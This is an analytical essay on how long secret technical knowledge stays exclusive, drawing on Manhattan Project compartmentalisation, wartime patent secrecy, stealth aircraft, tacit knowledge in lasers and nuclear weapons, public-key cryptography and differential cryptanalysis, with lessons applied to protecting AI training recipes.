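Szilard had helped start the silence that Flerov noticed. Weart, a historian of physics, puts him at the centre of the first arguments over nuclear secrecy in 1939, when Szilard wanted physicists to keep fission results from Germany. By 1944 he was attacking secrecy inside the project. These positions are compatible because he wanted scientists to keep their work from outsiders but share it with each other, much as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos.

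Leo Szilard's main example of the harm done by restricting communication between research groups was the size of the bomb. From autumn 1940, officials prohibited free exchange between groups working on uranium. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission, while Harold Urey's group was studying how to separate uranium-235. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements, but they had too little contact with Urey's group to realise that separated uranium would make a small bomb possible. The US government learned this in mid-1941 from the British, whose physicists could discuss both subjects.

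His second example was uranium separation. He called both methods at Oak Ridge clumsy and thought physicists would probably have found a faster and cheaper one if they had had access to the basic facts. He argued that because nobody could predict who would have the idea, the only safe course was to inform a large group.

The dates weaken the first example. Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch worked out in Britain in March 1940 that a bomb needed only kilograms of uranium-235, while other estimates ran to tons. The American ban on free exchange came months later, so American physicists could still talk to each other that spring and missed the result anyway. Fermi's interests may explain part of this, since Mark Oliphant, a physicist who visited from Britain in 1941, found him concerned with whether a reactor would work, not with bombs. Szilard also complained of inadequate funding until the end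 of 1941, and TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first* blames the early stagnation partly on a decision to keep foreign-born scientists off the committees. Compartmentalization probably prolonged the American mistake, but it can't have caused all of it.

The project's results also count against some of Szilard's predictions. He gave K-25 and the Hanford reactors about even odds of working, and both worked. The Hanford reactors at first shut down because fission was producing a gas that absorbed neutrons, but du Pont's engineers got them running with spare fuel channels they had added as a safety margin. Szilard had also suggested that German physicists might have a far better separation method, but they did not. None of this disproves the claim that a better method existed because, as Szilard admitted, nobody can count inventions that people did not make.

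Groves had a different view of the project's purpose, and considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of many critical components (Goldberg 1995, *Groves and the Scientists*). Most of the money went into plants, and people building a plant lose little time by not knowing what happens in the next one. In his memoirs, Groves defended compartmentalization partly by arguing that it kept people at their own jobs. He later testified that anyone who thought something was delaying the project by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly.

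The telephone could not have helped in the Columbia case, because Szilard and Fermi did not know that Urey's work bore on theirs and so had no delay to report. A manager can put two teams in contact only if someone realises that they have something to tell each other, and under strict compartmentalisation that person is usually the manager. Groves could recognise such connections fairly well in engineering schedules, but much less well in physics.

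### Patents that the government kept secret

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used patents to measure the effects of secrecy, which Szilard could only guess at. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could suspend a patent application and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, on roughly one application in 25, for inventions in radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and other fields. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, so an order could last from a few months to five years, depending on when the inventor had applied.

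Gross based his test on this accident of timing. He measured the gap in citations between secret and open patents of the same class and year, and compared that gap for early and late applications. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would mislead, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and those attract more citations anyway. He left out Manhattan Project patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

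Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to receive any later citation, relative to open patents of the same age. By another estimate, the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. Patent examiners added most citations at that time, so a missing citation more likely means that nobody had patented a closely related invention than that somebody had failed to give credit. The effect came mainly from inventions that would have followed within three or four years, and it faded afterwards. Gross concludes that other inventors eventually returned to the ideas, but that a generation of follow-on work was missing.

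The orders also changed what firms worked on. For each firm and field of technology, Gross estimated the chance of filing at least one patent in a five-year period as

β × (share of the firm's wartime applications in that field under secrecy) + a constant for the firm and field + a constant for the period

with a separate β for each period. The more of a firm's applications the government had kept secret, the likelier the firm was to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mostly from small firms and from firms without government research contracts. Some of them may have gone on inventing and simply stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts that this explains most of the effect, because large firms are better placed to protect inventions in other ways, and they reacted less. Sales suffered too. He searched du Pont's product catalogues for 572 chemical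 terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. In 1944 and 1946, almost none of the terms from secret patents were there, against about a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy.

Firms with wartime research contracts showed no detectable loss of citations. They could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and they had a customer for it. Secrecy apparently did the least harm when an invention's owner could still work with the people who needed it. That finding should apply to AI better than the 15 percent figure, since Gross studied secrecy between firms, not within them, and in a period before computers.

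Gross also found good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and in other patents from 1945, when the orders ended. This is poor evidence that the inventions stayed out of enemy hands, because spies do not publish what they steal. The material that Fuchs passed to Moscow would have looked just as well protected by this measure.

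### Stealth knowledge and the A-12

The US military kept using compartments after the war. The strictest are special access programmes, which add a need-to-know restriction to the ordinary levels of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Someone with a Top Secret clearance can therefore work on one secret aircraft without being allowed to learn about another. The Air Force used special access programmes to protect two stealth aircraft, the B-2 and the F-117A, according to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced on FindLaw. Stealth aircraft are hard to detect by radar, and their design, materials and manufacture were among the government's most closely guarded secrets.

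In 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop another stealth aircraft, the carrier-based A-12. The Pentagon cancelled the $4.8 billion contract in 1991, saying the companies had failed to meet its terms. By then it had paid them $2.7 billion and they had spent $3.88 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Dispenses ‘Rough Equity’ in Ruling on State Secrets*. The government demanded $1.3 billion back. DefenceTalk's *Supreme Court Takes No Sides in Stealth Plane Case* reports that the companies sued for $1.2 billion and said they could have met the contract if the Air Force had shared its stealth technology. They argued that the government had "superior knowledge" of how to build such an aircraft and had failed to share it. They also claimed that the contract had relied on later classified disclosures, according to Donohue (2011), in *High Court Hears Oral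 Argument in State Secrets Privilege Case*.

The court had to open the compartments to test this claim. The government let ten members of the companies' legal team see restricted material on the two earlier aircraft, and military secrets leaked as a result, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*. The Air Force warned that going further would endanger more secrets, and the trial court ended the inquiry. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously left both sides without the money they sought, a result Justice Scalia called "rough, very rough, equity".

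No court ever decided whether the Air Force's knowledge would have saved the A-12, and the companies had a strong financial reason to say it would. Their account is plausible, though, because the A-12 needed a technology that another part of the same military had already mastered. In such a case, compartments can make a government pay twice for one discovery. If the companies were wrong, the secrecy deprived them only of an argument in court. Either way, only the officials who ran the compartments could have compared the programmes in time. Pentagon managers who want to know whether separation is holding back their programmes need at least a few engineers with access to both sides.

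### Apple and the first iPhone

Private firms use the same methods, though they have no power to classify information. Apple's development of the first iPhone, released in 2007, is a well-documented case. Scott Forstall, who led its software, described the arrangements under oath in Apple's 2012 patent trial against Samsung. Steve Jobs, then chief executive, had forbidden him to hire anyone from outside the company to work on the user interface. Forstall could recruit any employee, but he couldn't tell them what they would be working on, only that they would have to give up nights and weekends. The team took over a floor of a building in Cupertino, and some of its laboratories were behind four badge readers.

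Apple also separated the software from the hardware. In *The Untold Story*, a 2008 article for *Wired*, Fred Vogelstein reported that hardware engineers tested circuits loaded with fake software, while software engineers worked on circuit boards in wooden boxes. Only about 30 senior people had seen the whole phone when Jobs announced it.

Nobody knows how fast an open team would have finished the iPhone, so its success doesn't show that the secrecy did little harm. But several things made the secrecy manageable. The hardware and software met at an interface that engineers could specify in advance, so each team could use a substitute for the other's work. Jobs and a few senior people could see both and settle conflicts. The design also had to stay secret only until the phone went on sale, when anyone could buy one and take it apart.

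An AI training recipe is harder to split in this way. A data team can test a new mixture of text on a small stand-in model, but some effects appear only with a particular architecture or at full scale, so the team sometimes needs results from the real model. In that respect, the team is more like the physicists at Los Alamos than the control panel operators at Oak Ridge.

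## Know-how that is not written down, from lasers to language models

A thief who copies a data team's files gets only what the team wrote down. The rest of what the team knows is tacit knowledge, know-how that cannot be fully written down and passes mainly through working together. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century, remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that Polanyi wanted to keep the state from planning science, and that the idea gave him a good argument for leaving scientists alone because no official could possess their tacit knowledge.

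The sociologist Harry Collins claimed that all knowledge is partly tacit, even algebra. Teachers explain how to get all the x's on one side of an equation without listing the rules for what counts as the same x. Collins thought the tacit part would be easiest to see in an experiment, where the equipment either works or doesn't.

### A laser that nobody built from the paper

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) used the TEA laser as his case, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. It is hard to build because the current tends to collapse into a single arc instead of passing evenly through the dense gas. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working early in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in 1970. Collins studied the seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to by the summer of 1971. Two were government laboratories and five were university departments.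 He also interviewed scientists at five North American laboratories that had been involved in passing on the technique.

The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Plenty had been written about the laser, including preprints and internal reports, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

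In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins later gave an example of what the documents left out. A circuit diagram shows a line from a capacitor to the laser's top electrode. A reader naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the lead so long that its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) stops the laser from working. Visitors to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up beside the electrode.

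A sentence in a paper could have supplied such details, but the scientists who built the lasers often didn't know which ones mattered. The Canadian scientists realised only from experience that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Scientists could also think a detail mattered more than it did. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the shapes impossible to make, but another filed them roughly from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

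Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The study therefore mixes knowledge that scientists could not put into words with knowledge they chose to withhold. The first kind is the main obstacle for a thief who has a company's internal documents.

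Collins qualified this finding in his footnotes. An American university was trying to build a laser from a later article that gave scale drawings and part numbers, but it had started by telephoning the authors. Collins also allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory had been at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

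Delays can be much longer. Russian researchers measured the quality factor of sapphire, roughly how long a crystal keeps ringing, about 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the result in 1999. Collins (2001) attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*.

### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to nuclear weapons, a closely guarded technology. They argued that if weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb to some extent, even with the old drawings. A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives a fuller version of the case.

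Physicists badly underestimated how hard it would be to build an atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because building a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. Within three years, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on explosives, metals and electrical circuits.

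Even with some of the world's fastest computers, nuclear weapons designers in the late 1980s described their work as an art. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's yield was within 25 percent of it. One tried to put his knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgement. But MacKenzie reports that the minority of weapons staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

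Britain's attempt to copy the American plutonium bomb was a direct test of how much it helps to have worked on the original. More than 20 members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and the attempt began in 1947, after American law had ended the collaboration. Former members of the mission wrote a manual from memory, and Klaus Fuchs remembered especially well because he had been spying. They could list the components and explain the principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The blocks of explosive also shrank unevenly as they set, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

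The British also changed the design, partly because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb. They tested their bomb in October 1952, five years after the project began, which was longer than the original project had taken. Tacit knowledge explains only part of the extra time, since the project was also short of plutonium and other government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff.

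The Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos. It built its first atomic bomb in four years, faster than Britain, which did have Los Alamos veterans. Stalin gave his project a priority that the British project never had, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of experienced staff, but it does suggest that money and urgency can make up for a lot of missing know-how.

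### States that managed without contact

One objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that the bomb spread anyway. The Soviet Union, France and China all built one without much personal contact with an earlier successful team, and each country's first test worked. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed in its first two tests despite having free access to Los Alamos's documents, but these failures are poor evidence about copying because Livermore had deliberately tried a different material.

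MacKenzie replies that these countries repeated the work more than they copied it. As far as anyone can tell, every later programme took longer than the Manhattan Project, although its scientists already knew that a bomb was possible. He admits that the timings do not show how much of each programme went into designing the weapon and how much into producing its uranium or plutonium, which was the larger industrial job. He also accepts that engineers can bring relevant skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb took that step faster than the Americans had, which suggests that a team needs less outside help once it has built something similar.

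Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. This seems about right. MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction, which fits if the amount of friction can vary greatly depending on who is trying to build the weapon.

### Fogbank

A country can also lose its own know-how. In the 1980s American factories made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the decision to make it again came in 2000, when the responsible agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, had few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Problems making Fogbank again cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to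 September 2008, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The Los Alamos laboratory later traced the trouble to an impurity, a finding summarized in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*. One of the original ingredients had contained the impurity, but modern cleaning methods removed it. The original makers had apparently not known that the material depended on it, so even perfect records of what they thought they were doing would not have helped much.

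But GAO also blamed poor management. The weapons agency knew that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks and had a sensible plan for it, but opened the new plant about a year late and did not use its pilot plant as intended. Nuclear Watch, which opposes new warheads, argues that officials used the lost knowledge to justify designing replacement warheads when production only needed more attention. The agency says, in an account posted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that the new material is at least as good as the old. The agency was determined to recover the knowledge and did so at a cost that was small for a nuclear weapons programme.

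### Training logs and open recipes

Software should depend less on unwritten know-how than lasers or warheads do, because code runs the same way for a thief as for its author. Much of an AI training recipe is code, but the recipe doesn't include a record of what engineers did when the training run went wrong. Meta published such a record in 2022 with OPT-175B, a language model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3.

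The run took about two months on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers replaced more than 100 machines. Several times the model's error suddenly shot up, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and tried again. They learned to tell from the model's internal numbers which copies were healthy enough to restart from. OpenAI had published GPT-3's size, data mixture and main settings two years earlier, but the paper contained little about these problems or how to handle them.

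Engineers have since automated much of that work. Dennis describes the same change in biology, where the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA, needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory until companies built machines to do it. In AI the equivalent is shared training software, and some developers now release everything that goes with it. For OLMo 3 (2025), the research institute Ai2 published the data, the code and saved copies of the model from different stages of training.

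Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, went further in its *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) and described its mistakes. About two days into training a model called SmolLM3, the company's engineers noticed that the model was scoring worse than an older, smaller one had at the same stage. The cause was a bug that gave different chips the same random starting numbers when they shared one layer of the model. The bug had not appeared in earlier trials because they were small enough to run without splitting the model across chips. An engineer who reads the playbook can check for this in minutes. The playbook covers a model of three billion weights, though, and nobody outside the frontier developers knows which faults appear only on tens of thousands of chips.

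### Reproducing a paper from its text

OpenAI's PaperBench, a benchmark released in April 2025, measures something close to what Collins studied. An AI agent must reproduce the results of one of 20 machine-learning papers by writing its own code, without seeing the authors' code. The authors helped break their papers into checklists, with 8,316 items in all, and supplied notes on points the papers had left unclear. So even these well-regarded papers needed additions before it was fair to ask an outsider to reproduce them.

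The best agent at release, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent. On a subset of three papers, machine learning PhD students and graduates reached 41 percent after 48 hours of work (best of three attempts), while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 percent. o1 led at first, but the people overtook it after about a day. Both models are now very old by the field's standards, so their scores are at best a lower bound on what agents can do today.

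The human score of 41 percent might mean that the papers omitted essential know-how, or only that two days was too short. PaperBench withholds the original code, which makes its task harder than that of a thief who has taken the repository. But its experiments are small, whereas a thief who wants to train a leading model has to make the recipe work at full scale.

### How much the missing know-how protects

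For a company that has never trained a large model, stolen documents would be a bit like the laser papers, in that they would show that something works without giving enough help in making it work. Engineers at a company that already trains strong models have their own experience of failed runs, so they may need a stolen recipe mostly to tell them what to try next. The most likely buyers of a frontier developer's secrets are other capable developers, so the need for unwritten know-how protects least against them.

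Even a modest delay in getting a stolen method to work can matter. If methods in general improve threefold a year, a 2x method stays ahead for 7.6 months, so a rival that takes three months to get it working has 4.6 months left. At sixfold a year, the rival has only 1.6 months left. The three months are an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement for AI, and the delay might almost disappear if the rival hired one of the method's inventors.

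AI assistance probably reduces the delay most for know-how that is missing from a given document but common in the field. A model trained on thousands of forum posts and bug reports can tell a beginner the equivalent of "keep the capacitor lead short". An agent can also try many variations overnight, which replaces some of the apprenticeship with trial and error. Agents can suggest what to do next, unlike the tools Iraq acquired for its nuclear weapons program. By 1991 Iraq had obtained furnaces, presses and weapons-related computer programs from abroad, but these did not make up for its inexperience, and it still had no finished bomb design.

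AI agents help less with problems that appear only in very large training runs, because each trial may take weeks on thousands of chips and the public record contains few examples to learn from. A developer's own use of agents may weaken the protection this difficulty provides. When engineers diagnose a failing run with a coding agent, the software can save the whole exchange, including false starts, and a thief can copy the log.

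## How long secret ideas last, with cryptography as the main case

A rival does not need to steal a log if its own researchers have the same idea. AI companies rarely disclose what they discovered and when, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often rivals rediscover their ideas. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, has better records because people who had kept two of its major discoveries secret later published dated accounts. An expert could explain either discovery in a few minutes. Academics rediscovered the one held by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, after about four years. The computer company IBM's discovery stayed secret for about sixteen years.

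### How GCHQ found public-key cryptography

Traditional codes require the sender and receiver to share a secret key before they exchange any messages. In the 1960s the need for secure communications was growing fast and managing the keys took a great deal of labour, according to *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, slides by the former GCHQ mathematician Clifford Cocks (2008). His colleague James Ellis wondered whether the two sides needed to share a secret at all. Ellis found a clue in a 1944 report from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, which described a scheme where the receiver of a call adds noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only noise, but the receiver knows exactly what noise was added and can subtract it. The sender doesn't need to know any secret.

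By 1970 Ellis had proved that something similar was possible for digital messages, but he had no practical method. Cocks found one in 1973. In a toy version, the receiver multiplies two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 33, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The receiver keeps the 7 secret. Finding it requires the two primes, because 33 × 7 must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 and by 10, the numbers one less than each prime. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to split a product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long.

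In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a different method, which lets two people agree on a secret key while communicating in public. Suppose both know the numbers 3 and 7. One picks a secret power, 2, and sends the remainder when 3² is divided by 7, which is 2. The other picks 4 and sends the remainder for 3⁴, which is 4. Each raises the number they received to their own secret power, takes the remainder again and gets 2, which is their shared key. With large enough numbers, an eavesdropper who has seen everything they sent cannot work out the key.

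Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found RSA, named after their initials. Cocks's method is a special case of it. GCHQ's lead was six years on the concept, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had also found a clumsier way to agree on a key in public by 1974.

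GCHQ kept its own work secret for another twenty years. Diffie had heard hints about Ellis and met him in 1982, but The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* reports that Ellis revealed nothing beyond the remark "you did more with it than we did". In December 1997, shortly after Ellis died, the agency released his history of the work. A spokesman attributed the release to a government drive for openness, according to a press report preserved on the mailing list Cypherpunks (1997). Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had developed the ideas in parallel.

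Ellis's remark to Diffie was fair. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, thinks GCHQ missed the significance of its discovery. He also notes in his newsletter Crypto-Gram (1998) that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, an American secure telephone, came only in the mid-1980s, long after academics had developed the technology. Ellis defended the secrecy in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, arguing that most scientists gain from publishing, whereas cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least about it. That is a good argument for hiding a weakness in somebody else's code, but a weaker one for hiding a method whose main use is to let strangers communicate safely, since strangers can use it only if they know about it.

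### The attack that IBM kept quiet

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt data passing between its cash machines and central computer. IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The government published every step of the cipher, but not the reasons for its design.

DES encrypts 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. One of the designers, Don Coppersmith, eventually explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) which attack the tables had to resist.

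The attack, differential cryptanalysis, works on pairs of messages. Mixing a message with a key flips the message's bits wherever the key has a 1, so mixing two messages with the same key preserves the difference between them. For example, 1011 and 1101 differ in their two middle bits, and mixing both with the key 0111 gives 1100 and 1010, which also differ in their two middle bits. An attacker who knows nothing about the key therefore still knows the difference between the two inputs to a table. The attacker can learn a little more from the tables because some output differences are more common than others. For one table and one input difference, 8 of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output difference. If the table spread its output differences evenly over the 16 possibilities, only 2 would.

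The attacker follows the most likely differences from round to round, multiplying their probabilities, and can deduce bits of the key when a pair of encrypted messages shows the predicted difference at the end. IBM's designers arranged the tables and the wiring between them to make such patterns rare. The best remaining pattern holds over every two rounds with a probability of 35/8192, or about 0.4 percent. An attacker can bypass a few rounds at the ends but has to get through about twelve, so the pattern must hold six times in a row, which happens about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli researchers who made the attack famous, estimated that breaking DES would take about that many messages, all chosen by the attacker and encrypted by someone with the key.

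The IBM team knew all this by 1974. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, IBM kept the design rules secret. Coppersmith says that publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many ciphers, and would have weakened the American lead in cryptography.

The silence led many people to suspect that the tables hid a "trap door" for the government. They had some grounds, because the NSA had also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48 before the two settled on 56, according to an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL. Coppersmith was not neutral, since he had helped design DES and wrote partly to dispel the suspicion, but Biham and Shamir's results support him. Their first paper, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, describes an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes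 on a personal computer and could beat an exhaustive search of the keys for versions with up to 15 of the real cipher's 16 rounds.

### Why one secret lasted four times as long

Some of the same people had a chance to discover both public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis. In September 1976, the year Diffie and Hellman announced public-key cryptography, they, Merkle and four colleagues finished a report on DES in which they worked out several of IBM's unpublished rules from the published tables. They could see some of the precautions against differential cryptanalysis but didn't work out the attack itself, so IBM's secret can't have lasted longer simply because the outsiders were less able.

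The need for public-key cryptography was easier to see, because anyone who thought about computer networks could tell that strangers would want to communicate securely and had no practical way to share keys beforehand. The mathematics had been in textbooks since the eighteenth century. Diffie and Hellman had the same problem and the same mathematics to work with, so they did not need Ellis's clue from Bell Labs.

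Differential cryptanalysis needed even less mathematics, but few people outside government were trying to break modern ciphers in 1974, and the NSA later tried to restrain some of those who were. DES was fully documented, but IBM had designed it to resist this attack, so researchers had little to gain by trying it there. The first public successes were against FEAL, a weaker cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break a four-round version, and Biham and Shamir began work the same year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir's papers soon followed. Several researchers were working on the idea within about two years of den Boer's attack, after fourteen years without any public sign of it.

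The number of people working on a problem can by itself make a large difference to how long a secret lasts. Suppose that each capable group has a 5 percent chance of solving the problem in any year, independently of the others. With one group, the secret has an even chance of lasting 13.5 years. With five groups, that falls to 2.7 years. The 5 percent is invented, but the ratio between the two lifetimes depends little on that figure.

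IBM's team also apparently missed linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It needs less text than differential cryptanalysis and does not require the attacker to choose the messages. Coppersmith describes a stricter design rule that would have protected DES better against it, but as far as he remembers, the team did not use that rule. Matsui found his attack within about three years of the open publication of differential cryptanalysis, which IBM's team had known since 1974. The team may have moved on to other work, and nobody outside the NSA knows what its staff had found. Still, the episode fits Gross's finding that secrecy around wartime patents delayed follow-on inventions.

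### The theory of multiple discovery

Scientists and inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. In their 1922 article *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus and the telephone. They explained the pattern by shared prior knowledge. They argued that it matters little who builds the first steamboat, because somebody will build one once a society has boats, steam engines and a supply of able people.

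In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries are normally made independently by more than one person. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and 17 involved four. Merton argued that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been multiple if publication had not led others to drop the same work. He pointed out that scientists act as if they believe this, since they rush to publish for fear that someone else will make the discovery first.

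By this reasoning, secrecy should lead to more independent discoveries of the same idea than publication does. GCHQ did not publish its work on public-key cryptography, so Diffie and Hellman kept working on the problem. Two AI companies that hide their results from each other will sometimes duplicate each other's experiments, even without spying.

The theory has weaknesses, though. Merton could not count ideas that nobody found a second time. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, noticed in 1963 that the numbers of double, triple and quadruple discoveries roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when many people reach at random for a limited stock of ideas. If μ is the average number of discoverers per idea, there should be μ/3 triple discoveries for each double one. Merton's 51 and 179 give a μ of about 0.85. The chance that at least one other group finds an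 idea that somebody already has is then

1 − e^(−0.85) ≈ 0.57

On that estimate, more than four in ten secrets would never be discovered independently. The figure is rough, because Merton's collection was not a random sample and priority disputes make some multiple discoveries easier to find than others. But it suggests that Ogburn and Thomas's word "inevitable" was too strong.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that many entries on the 1922 list were different solutions to one general problem. Cocks's method and RSA are similar enough that this objection doesn't apply. It is harder to judge whether an AI developer has made the same discovery as a competitor if it learns to train reasoning models a few months later, by a method that differs in a dozen details.

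The theory also does not predict when a second discovery will come. It is consistent with a gap of either four or sixteen years, and a security team needs to know which to expect when deciding how much to spend on protecting an idea.

### Secrets that left with staff

American courts have used the theory anyway. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether state trade secret law conflicted with federal patent law. It found no conflict, partly because it reasoned that a hidden invention probably won't stay exclusive for long, and it cited Merton for this. Trade secret law protects owners against theft and broken promises, but anyone may invent the same thing independently or take a product apart to learn how it was made.

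The dispute was about a secret that left with employees. Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee, began research in 1949 on growing synthetic crystals that detect radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one 17 inches across, which nobody else had done. Several employees left and formed or joined Bicron, a company set up in August 1969 to compete with Harshaw. By April 1970, about eight months later, Bicron had grown a 17-inch crystal, which had taken Harshaw seventeen years.

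Porcelain is an older example. Europeans imported Chinese porcelain for centuries but could not work out from it how to make their own. In 1708 Johann Friedrich Böttger, an alchemist whom the ruler of Saxony was holding in custody, helped to discover the method. The ruler opened a factory at Meissen in 1710, in a castle that was easy to guard, and Böttger is said to have divided the recipe so that one man knew the clay mixture and another the glaze.

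Claudius du Paquier, an official in Vienna, began hiring Meissen's staff. His first important recruit, an enameller called Christoph Hunger, arrived in 1717 but knew too little. Samuel Stölzel, who had worked with the clay and the kilns, came in 1719, and Vienna was soon making true porcelain. Meissen's monopoly had lasted about nine years. Dividing the knowledge among workers probably helped for a while, since hiring one man was not enough, but it couldn't stop a competitor from hiring again. Meissen also gained expertise from Vienna when Stölzel returned in 1720 with a talented painter, Johann Höroldt.

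### What surveys of companies found

Famous cases may be unusual, and surveys of ordinary companies give a better idea of what is typical. The best known is a 1985 survey of 100 firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) describes the firms as heavy spenders on research in thirteen manufacturing industries. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and detailed information about how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

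Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen used a 2014 survey in which firms in Flanders, Belgium, answered Mansfield's questions. Of 423 firms that did research, 65 percent said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors, and 46 percent said that somebody had imitated their products or processes in the past ten years. Leaks took an average of 15 months, according to the 82 firms that estimated the delay, and imitation came an average of 19 months after a product reached the market, according to 97 firms. The internet had apparently not made leaks any faster, but many respondents found the timing questions hard to answer, so the similarity to Mansfield's figures may be partly luck.

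In the Flemish survey, firms with more outside consultants working on their premises reported more leaks, as did firms in industries where leaks were common. Patents, which require an inventor to describe the invention in public, made no detectable difference to leaks. Firms whose decisions had leaked were about 17 percentage points more likely to be imitated. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show for certain that the leaks caused the imitation.

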